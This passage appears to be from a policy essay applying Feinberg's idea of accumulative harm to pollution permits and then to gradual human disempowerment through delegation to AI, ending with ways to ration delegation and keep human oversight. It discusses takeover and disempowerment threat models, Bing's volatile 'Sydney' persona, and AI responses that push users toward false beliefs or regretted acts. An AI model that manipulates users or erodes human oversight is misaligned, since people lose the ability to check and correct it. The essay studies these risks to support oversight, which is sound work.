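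Emissions from power plants fell from about 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although coal plants generated 25 per cent more electricity. The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, who report these figures in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013), judge the scheme a success but credit part of the fall to railway deregulation. It had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheap to transport, so some plants would have switched anyway. Most of the benefit turned out to come from people breathing fewer fine particles, and comparatively little from the recovery of lakes and forests. By 2010 emissions were down to about 5 million tons, far below the cap, but by then other regulations were causing most of the reduction.

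The evidence supports the cap more strongly than the trading. Ron Chan and colleagues, in *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (2018), estimated that in 2002 the scheme saved about $210 million compared with a uniform standard that achieved the same total emissions. But they also estimated that health damage was $2.4 billion greater than if each plant had emitted only what its own allowances covered. The scheme treated every ton the same wherever it was released, and trading moved some emissions to places where they reached more people.

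Rowell notes that where pollution goes also matters because, for many pollutants, harm does not rise in proportion to exposure. The same total can do more or less damage depending on how it is spread. If low doses are harmless, spreading the pollutant thinly may protect everybody. At the lake, 50 permits might be safe if their holders lived all around the shore but not if they all lived on one small bay.

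### Caps and taxes

Instead of issuing permits, the village could charge a fee for every kilo and let each household decide whether to pay. This also avoids both extremes that Feinberg rejects. Under a cap, the village knows the total but not how much it will cost households to stay within it. Under a fee, no household will spend more than the fee to avoid a kilo, but the total is uncertain. If the village knew what carting cost each household, it could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman, an American economist, showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that when a regulator is unsure of the costs, the better choice depends on how steeply the harm rises.

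Suppose every kilo of waste causes $200 worth of illness, starting with the first. Forty households could each have their waste carted away for $200 or less, so the village can aim for a total of 60 kg by issuing 60 tradable permits or by charging $200 a kilo. But it may have misjudged the cost of carting, which is equally likely to be $20 higher or $20 lower than estimated for every household.

- **If carting costs $20 more,** only thirty households find it cheaper than the fee, and the total is 70 kg. The extra ten kilos cause $2,000 worth of illness, but carting them away would have cost $2,110. The fee is better than the cap by $110.
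- **If carting costs $20 less,** fifty households choose it, and the total is 50 kg. Carting the extra ten kilos costs $1,910 and prevents $2,000 worth of illness, so the fee is better by $90.

On average, the fee is better by $100 a week. Weitzman's result gives the same figure. When the cost of avoiding one more kilo and the harm from one more kilo both change at a steady rate,

expected advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

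Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about costs, c is how fast the cost of avoiding one more kilo rises, and b is how fast the harm from one more kilo rises. In the village, σ² is 20² = 400, c is $2 and b is zero, because every kilo does the same harm. That gives 400 × 2 ÷ 8 = 100. If b is greater than c, the result is negative and the cap is better.

Suppose the lake is safe up to 60 kg and then fails all at once, causing $8,000 of illness. If carting costs more than the village expected, the fee lets the total reach 70 kg, and the village suffers $8,000 of illness to save $2,110 on carting. If carting costs less, the fee leads households to spend $1,910 to avoid 10 kg that would have hurt nobody. The cap is better in both cases.

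However, a sudden threshold is a good argument for a cap only if the village has a fair idea of where it lies. If the highest safe total is equally likely to be any whole number of kilos from 41 to 80, each extra kilo in that range adds a 1 in 40 chance of an $8,000 loss. The expected harm is $200 a kilo, the same as when the damage rose smoothly, so the fee is again better by $100 on average. People who care more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average loss, or who could never repair the lake, may still reasonably prefer the cap.

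### Charging everyone for the whole excess

Permits and fees both require someone to measure what each polluter emits. Cooter and Porat propose a rule for when an agency can measure only the total. The agency sets a target, and if the polluters together exceed it, each must pay for the entire excess.

Suppose five identical factories each do 150 units of harm, and each could prevent 50 units at a cost of 25. The best total is 500. If none of them cuts back, the total is 750 and every factory owes the whole excess of 250. A factory that spends 25 on prevention reduces its own bill by 50, even if the other four have already cut back. All five therefore cut back, the total falls to 500, and no factory owes anything. If they instead split the cost of the harm equally, each factory would save only 10 by spending 25, so none would have a reason to cut back.

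Making a careful factory pay for its neighbours' pollution seems unfair. Cooter and Porat reply that the agency never has to carry out this threat if everyone is rational and makes no mistakes. These are strong assumptions, and Cooter and Porat discuss several ways they could fail. A factory close to bankruptcy may not cut back, since it could not pay anyway, and this would increase everyone else's bill. If the agency mistakenly set the target at 400, each factory would owe 100 even after taking every sensible precaution.

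They recommend the rule only if the agency can measure the total harm and calculate the best total, and if there are not too many polluters. They think it would be impractical for motorists. 100 households may also be too many, since one stubborn family could leave the other 99 with a bill.

The rule works badly for sudden damage too. If the lake receives 100 kg and fails at 61, one household that stops discharging does not reduce the illness, so charging it for the illness gives it no reason to stop. The village would have to charge for the kilos above 60 instead. Cooter and Porat suggest that an agency unsure of the right target could start with a lenient one and lower it each year until the polluters begin to miss it. This is a sensible way to learn about harm that increases gradually, but it is dangerous if the lenient target is already past a threshold.

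### When the ration falls almost to zero

If the safe total is close to zero, rationing ends in something close to a ban. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The United States divided its quota among a few producers and importers according to how much each had produced or imported in 1986, and let them trade their shares.

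The evidence of damage grew, and industry found substitutes more easily than many had expected. In 1990 the governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Even the final rule allowed essential uses such as asthma inhalers. A United Nations-backed panel reported in 2023 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over the Antarctic.

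The ration had to shrink because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades. The village's lake is easier to manage because the current clears it every week. If the lake lost only a tenth of its waste each week, a steady discharge would build up to ten times the weekly amount, so the village could discharge only 6 kg a week to stay within a safe level of 60 kg. If the lake lost none, any steady discharge would eventually exceed that level, and the village could discharge only 60 kg in total.

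Carbon dioxide presents a similar problem. Pearce describes the remaining "carbon budget" as the difference between what people have already emitted and the amount that would take the world past its temperature targets. He says staying within it eventually requires net emissions of zero or less.

All of this is consistent with Feinberg's remedy. He objected to needlessly forbidding harmless and useful acts, and once good substitutes for CFCs existed, a near-total ban forbade very few such acts.

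### Six requirements

Permits have worked well for some pollutants and badly for others. They need the following conditions.

1. Someone must be able to measure each contribution in a common unit. Measuring the total is useful but may not reveal who is responsible. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. It took another year, and data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

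2. The regulator must know the threshold well enough for a reasonable margin of safety to cover the uncertainty. If the village knew only that its lake could take somewhere between 5 and 100 kg, a limit that was almost certainly safe would leave hardly any permits to share.

3. One contribution must be able to stand in for another. If a kilo near the village's water intake does twice as much harm as a kilo elsewhere, the village can require two permits for it. This becomes impractical if the harm of each contribution depends on details that no regulator can know in advance.

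4. There must be time to notice mistakes and correct them. Canada set limits on catches of northern cod off Newfoundland, but during the 1980s its scientists overestimated how many fish there were, partly because fishing fleets kept finding those that remained. The stock had collapsed by the time the government closed the fishery in 1992, and commercial fishing did not resume until 2024.

5. The regulator must be independent of the people who want more permits. When the European Union began its carbon market in 2005, national governments decided how many allowances their own industries received, and together they issued more than the industries needed. Prices collapsed once this became known in 2006, and by the end of 2007 the allowances were almost worthless. A regulator also needs to be independent of anyone who would gain power by exaggerating the danger.

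6. There must be a fair way to share the permits, or people who break the rules can reply that they never had a fair chance to keep them. Equal treatment may not be enough for this. Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries had used far fewer CFCs than rich ones, so they received extra time to stop and money from a common fund to pay for the change.

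## Whether losing collective control to AI is an accumulative harm

The villagers at the lake limit their waste because they have seen people fall ill. Anyone who wants to limit delegation to AI has to argue from a forecast of gradual disempowerment. Critics dispute how likely this outcome is, and it is also unclear whether it would be a harm in Feinberg's sense.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

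Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, consent and participation. Firms and governments have strong reasons to use AI instead. Once institutions can run without people, they may gradually stop serving people's interests, until people no longer have the means to correct them.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Firms produce what ordinary people want because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because firms need their work. If AI does the work instead, a much smaller share of national income will go to workers.

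People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60, and later produces 1,000, of which they receive 100. Workers can buy two thirds more than before, but their share of output has fallen from 60 to 10 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, perhaps because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. Early prosperity would not rule this out. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

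For states, the paper's main evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil or similar income, needs little from its citizens and tends to be less accountable to them. The evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect appears only from around 1980, after governments had taken over the revenue from foreign companies. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. A state that stops needing its citizens' taxes may therefore keep serving them if its institutions are already strong, though Norway still needs people to staff its courts, ministries and army.

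The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a sect that ruined all its members would eventually disappear. If AI systems write for one another, an idea could keep spreading no matter how much it harmed people. The paper's example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little harm. Users wrote about it online, their posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

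The claim that trouble spreads from one system to another matters most, because people usually expect one institution to correct another. Suppose AI puts most people out of work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This restores household incomes, but the government now depends on the companies for money, and citizens depend on the government. Citizens can no longer put pressure on the government by withholding work or taxes, and they have a new reason not to offend it. Pensioners already live on state payments and yet are a powerful group in most democracies. But their power depends on elections run by human officials and on human politicians who want their votes, so their example is not much reassurance if AI takes over those roles as well.

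### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause human extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, typically caused by one superintelligent system whose effects spread everywhere at once. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many AI systems that each disrupt some part of society. These disruptions reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes a collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

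She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals can break into household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

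Kasirzadeh uses "accumulative" more broadly than Feinberg does. Many of the contributions in her story are harmful by themselves. Someone who hacks a family's devices to steal their identities wrongs that family, and the cyberattack that starts the collapse is clearly a crime. The harm principle already supports laws against such acts, even if they never add up to anything worse. Her story mainly gives governments a reason to take those crimes more seriously.

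Gradual disempowerment is closer to Feinberg's idea, because a bank, a ministry and a newspaper could all contribute to it while doing their work well. Its outcome might also be harder to recognize as a harm. Kasirzadeh's story ends when the electricity fails and everyone can see that something has gone wrong, but an economy that people no longer control might grow faster than ever.

### Whether people would let it happen

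*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that both scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. In the past, people have organised against machines that threatened their living. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. The paper also predicts that AI will spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their laws and governments differ. If enough people expect to lose control, they may act to prevent it, which could make the forecast wrong. The paper calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI a "social singularity".

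This criticism is only partly fair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect firms and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't, and they think AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they become effective. But their argument from competition is very general, and competitive pressure does not always prevent cooperation. For example, governments gave up CFCs even though any one of them could have gained by cheating.

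The machine-breakers, however, mostly failed. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the mills kept mechanising. The critique acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but it does not say when resistance would succeed. Even then, a backlash might not preserve collective control, because a government frightened by riots could hand more of its policing to AI.

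The critique is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or worldwide, but it does not show that the risk is small. It may even strengthen the case for acting, because on Nefsky's account people have a reason not to contribute to a harm as long as it might still be avoided. A law limiting delegation would also be one of the reactions that the critique says the scenarios leave out.

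### Whose interests the loss would set back

Under Feinberg's test, an interest is set back if it is in a worse condition than it would otherwise have been in. An individual may have a substantial interest in collective control even though her own share of it was always tiny. In a country with 50 million voters, one vote almost never decides an election. But if the government abolished elections, each voter would lose much more than her one vote, because she would also lose the protection against bad government that everyone's votes provide together.

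Collective control protects people's health, income and safety by making it likely that somebody will notice a dangerous mistake and be able to correct it. Losing that protection plausibly sets back people's interests even before anything goes wrong, just as closing a town's only fire station makes every house there less secure even when none is on fire.

A defender of delegation may answer that people would be better off overall if AI made them richer and healthier than anyone before them. Feinberg's test concerns the condition of a particular interest, so a higher income does not cancel the loss of protection, but a legislature would have to weigh the two. How bad the loss is depends on whether the institutions that AI runs stay good. If they were certain to, people would lose mainly the satisfaction of governing themselves, which some value highly and others hardly at all. But nobody can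 be certain of that, and if the institutions went bad, people could no longer fix them.

This kind of setback may not show up in any one person's dealings with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest on whether they could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

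Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, about 270, there were signs that the user had actually done something against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

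These ratings are rough. Human raters came within one level of the model's rating over 95 per cent of the time, but the scale had only four levels, and "moderate" was just one level from "severe". The study also misses people who later regretted a message but never told Claude. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, risky conversations became more common over a year, but Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

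The larger difficulty is that the study measures whether individuals are disempowered, rather than whether people keep collective control. Under its definitions, a person who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered, since she still gets where she wants to go. That is sensible for an individual. But a caseworker who relies on an excellent AI system and forgets how to assess a claim would also count as fully empowered, even though the country would have one fewer person able to tell when the system is wrong. The study would rate the delegations that most worry Kulveit and his co-authors as harmless.

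One of its findings does bear on their argument. Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to the average conversation. Companies that train their models to please users in the short term may therefore make deferring to AI more attractive, without anyone intending it.

### Whether anyone's rights are violated

Most people delegate to AI willingly, and in Feinberg's view people are not wronged by what they consent to. But a shopkeeper who lets an AI system order her stock accepts only the risk that it will order the wrong things. She has not agreed to let courts hand over their appeals to AI. Likewise, a household that empties its tank into the lake accepts the effects of its own kilo, not of the other 99. The shopkeeper's complaint is weaker than it would be if she had not delegated, but she can consistently say that she would have accepted a limit that applied to everybody.

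People who refused to delegate have not consented to losing collective control, but they would lose it along with everyone else. It is less clear which of their rights this would violate. They have no general right that other people keep employing human clerks, just as the bankrupt grocers in Jubb's example had no right to their customers. The loss would more plausibly violate the right to take part in government. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes this right, along with the principle that a government's authority rests on the will of the people. If legislators pass whatever bills an AI system recommends, and none of them can assess its advice, citizens still vote but their votes decide very little. However, this right holds mainly against the state, so it gives people a complaint against a parliament or a ministry, but hardly against a bakery that lets AI do its accounts.

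More specific rights may be easy to lose in practice. European Union law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. One exception is for people who explicitly consent, though even they can ask for a human to review the decision. Suppose nearly every loan applicant consents because the automated answer comes sooner, and hardly anyone asks for a review. The bank then has little reason to keep loan officers who can review decisions properly. If it lets them go, the few applicants who still want a review will have a right to one, but nobody at the bank will be competent to do it. The other applicants wronged no one, because each gave up only their own protection.

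A permanent loss of control would fall mostly on people not yet born, who cannot consent to it. An act can harm people who do not yet exist. Someone who hides a bomb with a ten-year fuse in a nursery school, for example, harms children who were not alive when he hid it. Parfit's non-identity problem is more difficult. A large social change affects who meets whom and when they have children, and so, before long, who is born. A woman born in 2090 into a society run by AI would probably never have existed if earlier generations had kept control. She is therefore not worse off than she would otherwise have been, so she has suffered no setback under Feinberg's test.

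One could answer that the woman's institutions keep excluding her during her lifetime, which leaves her worse off than if they included her. But Feinberg holds that only human beings can invade an interest, and by 2090 there might be no human in a position to include her.

Living people who refused to delegate therefore have the strongest claim that their rights were violated, and that claim is mainly against the state. Anyone who finds this too narrow can separate harm from wrongdoing, as Simester and von Hirsch do, and justify a rule by the setback to people's interests alone.

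### Many small delegations or a few large ones

An accumulative harm must have many contributors, none of whom could cause it alone. Delegations to AI differ much more in their effects than the kilos of waste in the lake example. People could let AI draft a million emails without losing any collective control, but they might lose a good deal of it if a supreme court let AI decide its cases. The effect of a delegation also depends on what else people have delegated, as with the benefits office and the court that hears its appeals. Delegations can therefore combine like the chemicals in Kahn's example, which are harmless until they mix.

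A few large delegations might cause most of the loss of control. Suppose a country loses collective control if AI makes more than half of its decisions, weighted by importance. Ten large organisations, such as ministries and banks, are each responsible for 6 per cent of decisions, and a million households and small firms are responsible for the other 40 per cent. If everyone delegates their decisions to AI, the country loses control. No organisation is enough to cause this alone, so the harm is still accumulative. But if none of the households and small firms delegated, AI would still make 60 per cent of decisions, whereas if nine of the ten large organisations did not delegate, it would make only 46 per cent. Lawmakers could then regulate the ten organisations by name and leave households alone.

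Gradual disempowerment therefore fits the accumulative part of Feinberg's definition more easily than it fits his requirement that a right be violated. It is unclear how closely it resembles the example with ten organisations, because no public figures show how a country's important decisions are divided between people and AI. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed data on delegation to Claude, but the data count conversations regardless of their importance.

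In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. The rise did not continue steadily. In November 2025, "automated" conversations, a broader category in which Claude does a task with little input from the user, made up 45 per cent of conversations on Anthropic's consumer service, down four points from the previous report. "Augmented" conversations, in which people learn something, get feedback or work through a task with Claude, made up 52 per cent, and 53 per cent by February 2026, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

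Those shares leave out a good deal of delegation, because some of the most automated work was moving out of the consumer service. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that programming tasks were shifting to the interface that developers use to build Claude into their own software, where work needs much less human involvement. Automated sales and automated trading had at least doubled their share of this traffic in three months.

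In June, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat products with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude can work by itself for hours. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 exchanges between the user and Claude in chat, but only a single prompt from the user in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than chats on average. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks, and the rest from their using Claude Code for different tasks.

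These figures suggest that how much people delegate depends partly on the product they use, so the designers of AI products may influence the total more than most users do. The figures provide little evidence about collective control, because they give a blog post the same weight as a budget and don't distinguish tasks that people could easily take back from tasks that no person still knows how to do.

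### Better ideas for each person, fewer for the group

Experiments on creativity come closer to showing how individually harmless uses of AI can add up to a loss. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed experiments in which only some people used ChatGPT to come up with ideas. The original researchers had found that ChatGPT made people's ideas more creative, and the reanalysis found that it also made the ideas more alike. When the task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, 94 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". None of the nine did anything wrong, and each may have had a better idea than they would have had without ChatGPT.

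The narrowing can also favour one culture over another. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote about topics from their own cultures, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'.

In another experiment, reported in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025), Kumar and colleagues gave 1,100 people creative tasks, with only some of the people getting help from a language model. The help could improve people's results while they had it, but when everyone then worked alone, those who had received it sometimes did worse than those who hadn't.

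Variety matters to collective control because people who think differently are less likely to miss the same mistake. If every official who checks a budget starts from the same AI summary, ten officials may catch few more mistakes than one would. But these experiments tested toys and short pieces of writing, usually in a single session, and no participant had to correct an institution. Less variety might also be lost if people used different models or asked for more unusual ideas. The experiments are good evidence that a group can lose variety while its members gain, but we can infer little from them about how much a society would lose.

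### A threshold or a slope that feeds on itself

Nobody knows how much delegation would make humans lose collective control. Kulveit and his co-authors list the tipping points as a topic for future research, and Kasirzadeh does not set values for her critical thresholds either. There may be no sharp threshold if each delegation makes the next one more likely.

Suppose a country has 100 benefits offices. Each year, the share of human-run offices that switch to AI equals the share of all offices that have already switched, because the software improves with use and trained caseworkers become harder to find. If one office has switched at the start, the total rises to about 8 after three years, 28 after five, 72 after seven, and 99 after nine.

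In this example, the early contributions matter most. A second office switching at the start brings everything that follows forward by about a year, while an extra office switching after 72 already have brings the rest forward by only about two weeks. With Feinberg's garrison threshold, by contrast, the late withdrawals endanger everybody. So if delegation leads to more delegation, the premise that each contribution is harmless is weakest for the first few, made when the danger still seems remote. Their effect also depends on what other people choose to do afterwards, so it would still be a legal question whether the early contributors can fairly be held responsible for the result.

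Real offices could also switch back, as long as they could find people to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to become harder even before AI can do a job well, because firms and workers have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to replace. Hiring shows some early signs of this. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company has also been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

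A company that hires fewer beginners still has all its experts this year but may run short of them in twenty years. If there is a point of no return, it could come when too few experienced people remain to train new ones, and companies might pass it without noticing. These studies do not show that this is happening, because a few years of lower hiring could have other causes and an AI company is not a typical employer.

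In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 68 per cent told Anthropic that they learn more with AI, and 57 per cent said it had made their skills more valuable. People who delegated more to AI were just as likely as the rest to say they were learning more. But about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers. People are also poor judges of skills they no longer practise, and Anthropic accepts that the survey cannot rule out a loss of skill.

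People may also run out of time to check what AI does, even if they keep their skills. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked, according to Wilmers and colleagues. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If the agents wrote twice as much and people read no faster, reading would take the entire week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

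That limit is easier to measure than a threshold for collective control, but passing it would not mean people had lost control. Managers have never read everything their staff write. They check a sample and rely on employees to notice one another's mistakes. The same methods could work with AI agents if enough people still understand the work to tell whether the sample is right.

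## Whether delegation to AI can be rationed

A limit on delegation could aim to keep enough people in practice to check AI's work, while letting everyone else delegate. This would be the kind of middle course Feinberg wanted. But rationing by permit has six requirements, and delegation meets some much better than others.

Suppose a country has 1,000 officials who decide benefit claims. AI could decide all the claims quickly, but it occasionally makes a mistake that only a practised official would notice. The officials can catch these mistakes as long as at least 200 of them still decide claims by hand. The government could therefore license 800 officials to hand their claims to AI, or 750 with a safety margin of 50. With that margin, three quarters of claimants would still get the faster service, and the government would not have to show that any one official's delegation did harm.

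### What to count

A regulator has to measure each contribution in a common unit. Payrolls and case records show fairly well how many officials decide claims by hand. Delegation itself is harder to measure, because the same software can support a person's thinking or replace it. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17 per cent lower than other students on exams without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of answers showed no such decline. A regulator that counted hours of AI use would have treated the two groups alike.

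Counting the people who still work by hand avoids that problem, but an official could let AI write her ruling and then type it out herself. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring experts to give a detailed rationale for their judgements, or to describe in advance how a decision might fail. This may keep honest officials thinking, but AI can write a rationale too. Occasionally testing officials on claims they must decide without AI would be more reliable. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, considers the loss of an existing skill easy to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass.

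### If the number needed is unknown

In reality, nobody would know that the office needs exactly 200 practised officials. Suppose the number is equally likely to be anything from 100 to 400. If the government keeps 250 officials in practice, there is about an even chance that this is too few. To reduce the risk to one in ten, it must keep 370 and can license only 630. If the true number is 100, 270 officials are working by hand unnecessarily. The ration is still useful, because the government can license well over half the officials despite this uncertainty.

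The regulator could narrow the range by slipping cases that AI has decided wrongly into the officials' work and counting how many mistakes they catch. Airport security services do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. Such tests reveal little about mistakes that nobody has thought of yet. They also work only for a particular job, and nobody could use one to measure a whole country's collective control.

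The same amount of practice may also preserve more or less skill depending on who does it. Park and colleagues model skill as something that people gain by doing tasks and lose by delegating them:

change in skill = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Here H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks she delegates. α and β are the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε is a small term that allows for learning from scratch. Learning almost stops when D is close to 1, because she gets hardly any practice. It is also very slow when H is close to 0, because she has little skill to build on.

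In simulations where AI was 90 per cent as capable as a human expert, average skill settled at 0.159 if people could delegate freely, 0.305 if they had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and 0.528 if they had to do two fifths. The paper describes the one-fifth rule as preserving 92 per cent more skill than free delegation, which is true, but the base is very low. If the model is right, 1,000 officials who each worked without AI one day a week would lose most of their skill, while 200 who worked without it all week would keep theirs. Rowell makes a similar point about pollution, that bunching exposure together is sometimes safer than spreading it out.

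The evidence for the model is too weak to settle how a government should share out practice. Park and colleagues say the evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the sudden collapse the model predicts, which they call a hypothesis. The American aviation regulator has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often during quiet parts of a flight, so it evidently expects occasional practice to help.

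### A judge's ruling and a hundred travel bookings

Rationing also requires contributions to be interchangeable. Two officials' decisions on similar claims roughly are, but a judge's ruling and a hotel booking are not. If each permit covered one delegated decision and people could trade permits, a court could let AI decide whether the benefits office had broken the law, and offset this a hundred times over by paying people to book a hundred trips without AI.

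The regulator could require more permits for the ruling, but it would struggle to decide how many. The effect of a delegation depends on what else people have delegated, so the correct number would change whenever another institution delegated something.

Sorting decisions into classes is more practical. *When Not to Automate* (2026) gives organisations a checklist for deciding whether to automate a task. It covers how many months it takes to train someone, whether a manual backup exists, how long an interruption the organisation could tolerate, which other automated systems depend on the task, and what it would cost to reverse the change. The answers do not determine how many hotel bookings should count as one ruling, but a regulator could use them to set a separate limit for each profession and forbid trading between professions.

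### If skills take years to rebuild

A village can cut its discharges within a week of finding that its limit was too high, but a benefits office needs five years to train a competent official. Suppose the office has 250 officials in practice, has stopped training new ones, and loses 5 per cent of those remaining to retirement each year. If it resumes training now, only about 193 of the 250 will be left when the first trainees become competent, so the office will fall below 200 even with no extra permits. The regulator therefore has to count trainees as well, and set the limit by how many practised officials there will be in five years.

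If the office turns out to need 300 people, it is 50 short from the start, and the only people who can train more are the 250 who are already too few to catch the mistakes. Tomašev and colleagues add that junior staff build expertise by doing narrow, repetitive tasks, which are also the tasks organisations are most likely to delegate. The officials who work by hand should therefore get a mix of easy and difficult claims, not only the ones AI cannot handle.

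Recovery is slower still if the office has lost its means of teaching. In Park and colleagues' simulations, recovery took almost three times as long when an institution had lost a skill nearly completely as when individuals still remembered some of it. They therefore recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

### When the regulator delegates

The body that is supposed to limit delegation to AI may itself delegate to AI, whereas pollution in a lake does not make a water inspector worse at reading her instruments. If AI lets a benefits office decide ten times as many claims, the regulator has ten times as many decisions to review, and the cheapest way to review them is with AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that employing people also brings costs such as minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, which have few equivalents for AI.

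A regulator that replaces its inspectors with AI to save money depends on AI to find out whether people depend too much on AI. Suppose its system reports that 250 officials still regularly decide claims by hand, when 100 of them only sign what the software writes. An experienced inspector might notice, but the regulator no longer employs any. It would also struggle to hire new ones, since the best candidates are people who used to decide claims by hand. Those people become scarcer as delegation spreads, so the limit is most likely to fail when the country most needs it.

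A small human staff can still find common mistakes by checking decisions at random. If 1 per cent of decisions are wrong, inspectors who check 1,000 decisions will find about ten mistakes, whether AI has made a million decisions or a billion. The method is much weaker for rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 100,000 would affect 10,000 in a billion, but inspectors would have to check about 300,000 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one example.

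The regulator should therefore be among the last bodies to delegate. It can let AI search its records, but people should judge how many officials are still competent, where to set the limit and who gets an exemption. An auditor or court with its own practised staff should be able to check those judgements. These safeguards make failure less likely, but an auditor has the same reasons as the regulator to save money by delegating to AI.

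Even a regulator that delegates nothing to AI may not be independent. Governments are among the largest users of AI, so they could be issuing permits to their own ministries, much as European governments once gave their own industries too many carbon allowances. Other people would gain from too strict a limit. The 1,000 officials, for example, have jobs to protect, so they have a reason to claim that the office needs 400 of them.

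### Who has to work by hand

A pollution permit is valuable mainly to its holder, but a limit on delegation to AI also affects claimants. If one town's office always processes claims without AI, people in that town always wait longer. The government could spread the delay more fairly by choosing at random each month which claims go to human officials.

A lottery would not be enough if AI also made better decisions than people. A claimant who lost the draw would then face a higher chance of a wrongful refusal so that an official could stay in practice. The office could avoid this by having the official decide first, then compare her answer with the AI's before telling the claimant the result. This would take staff time, but it would still keep the official in practice.

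Fairness is harder to achieve between countries. A country with plenty of doctors can have some of them read scans without AI, but in a country with very few, the same rule might leave patients with nobody to read their scans. Developing countries got extra time and money to phase out CFCs, and poorer countries could reasonably ask for something similar.

Rationing could therefore work within a single profession if the regulator can test people's skills and maintain its own. It could not work as a single market in permits for every kind of decision, because there is no common unit for measuring how much each delegation matters. Governments and researchers have mostly considered tools that limit other things.

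| Tool | Type of limit | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Required human oversight | Prohibits high-risk systems that people cannot oversee | AI systems |
| Right to a human decision | Lets the person affected refuse an automated decision | Individual objections |
| Ban on delegating a particular decision | Prohibits | Types of decision |
| Automation tax | Prices | Tasks that AI takes over from workers |
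| Token tax | Prices | Text that a model processes |
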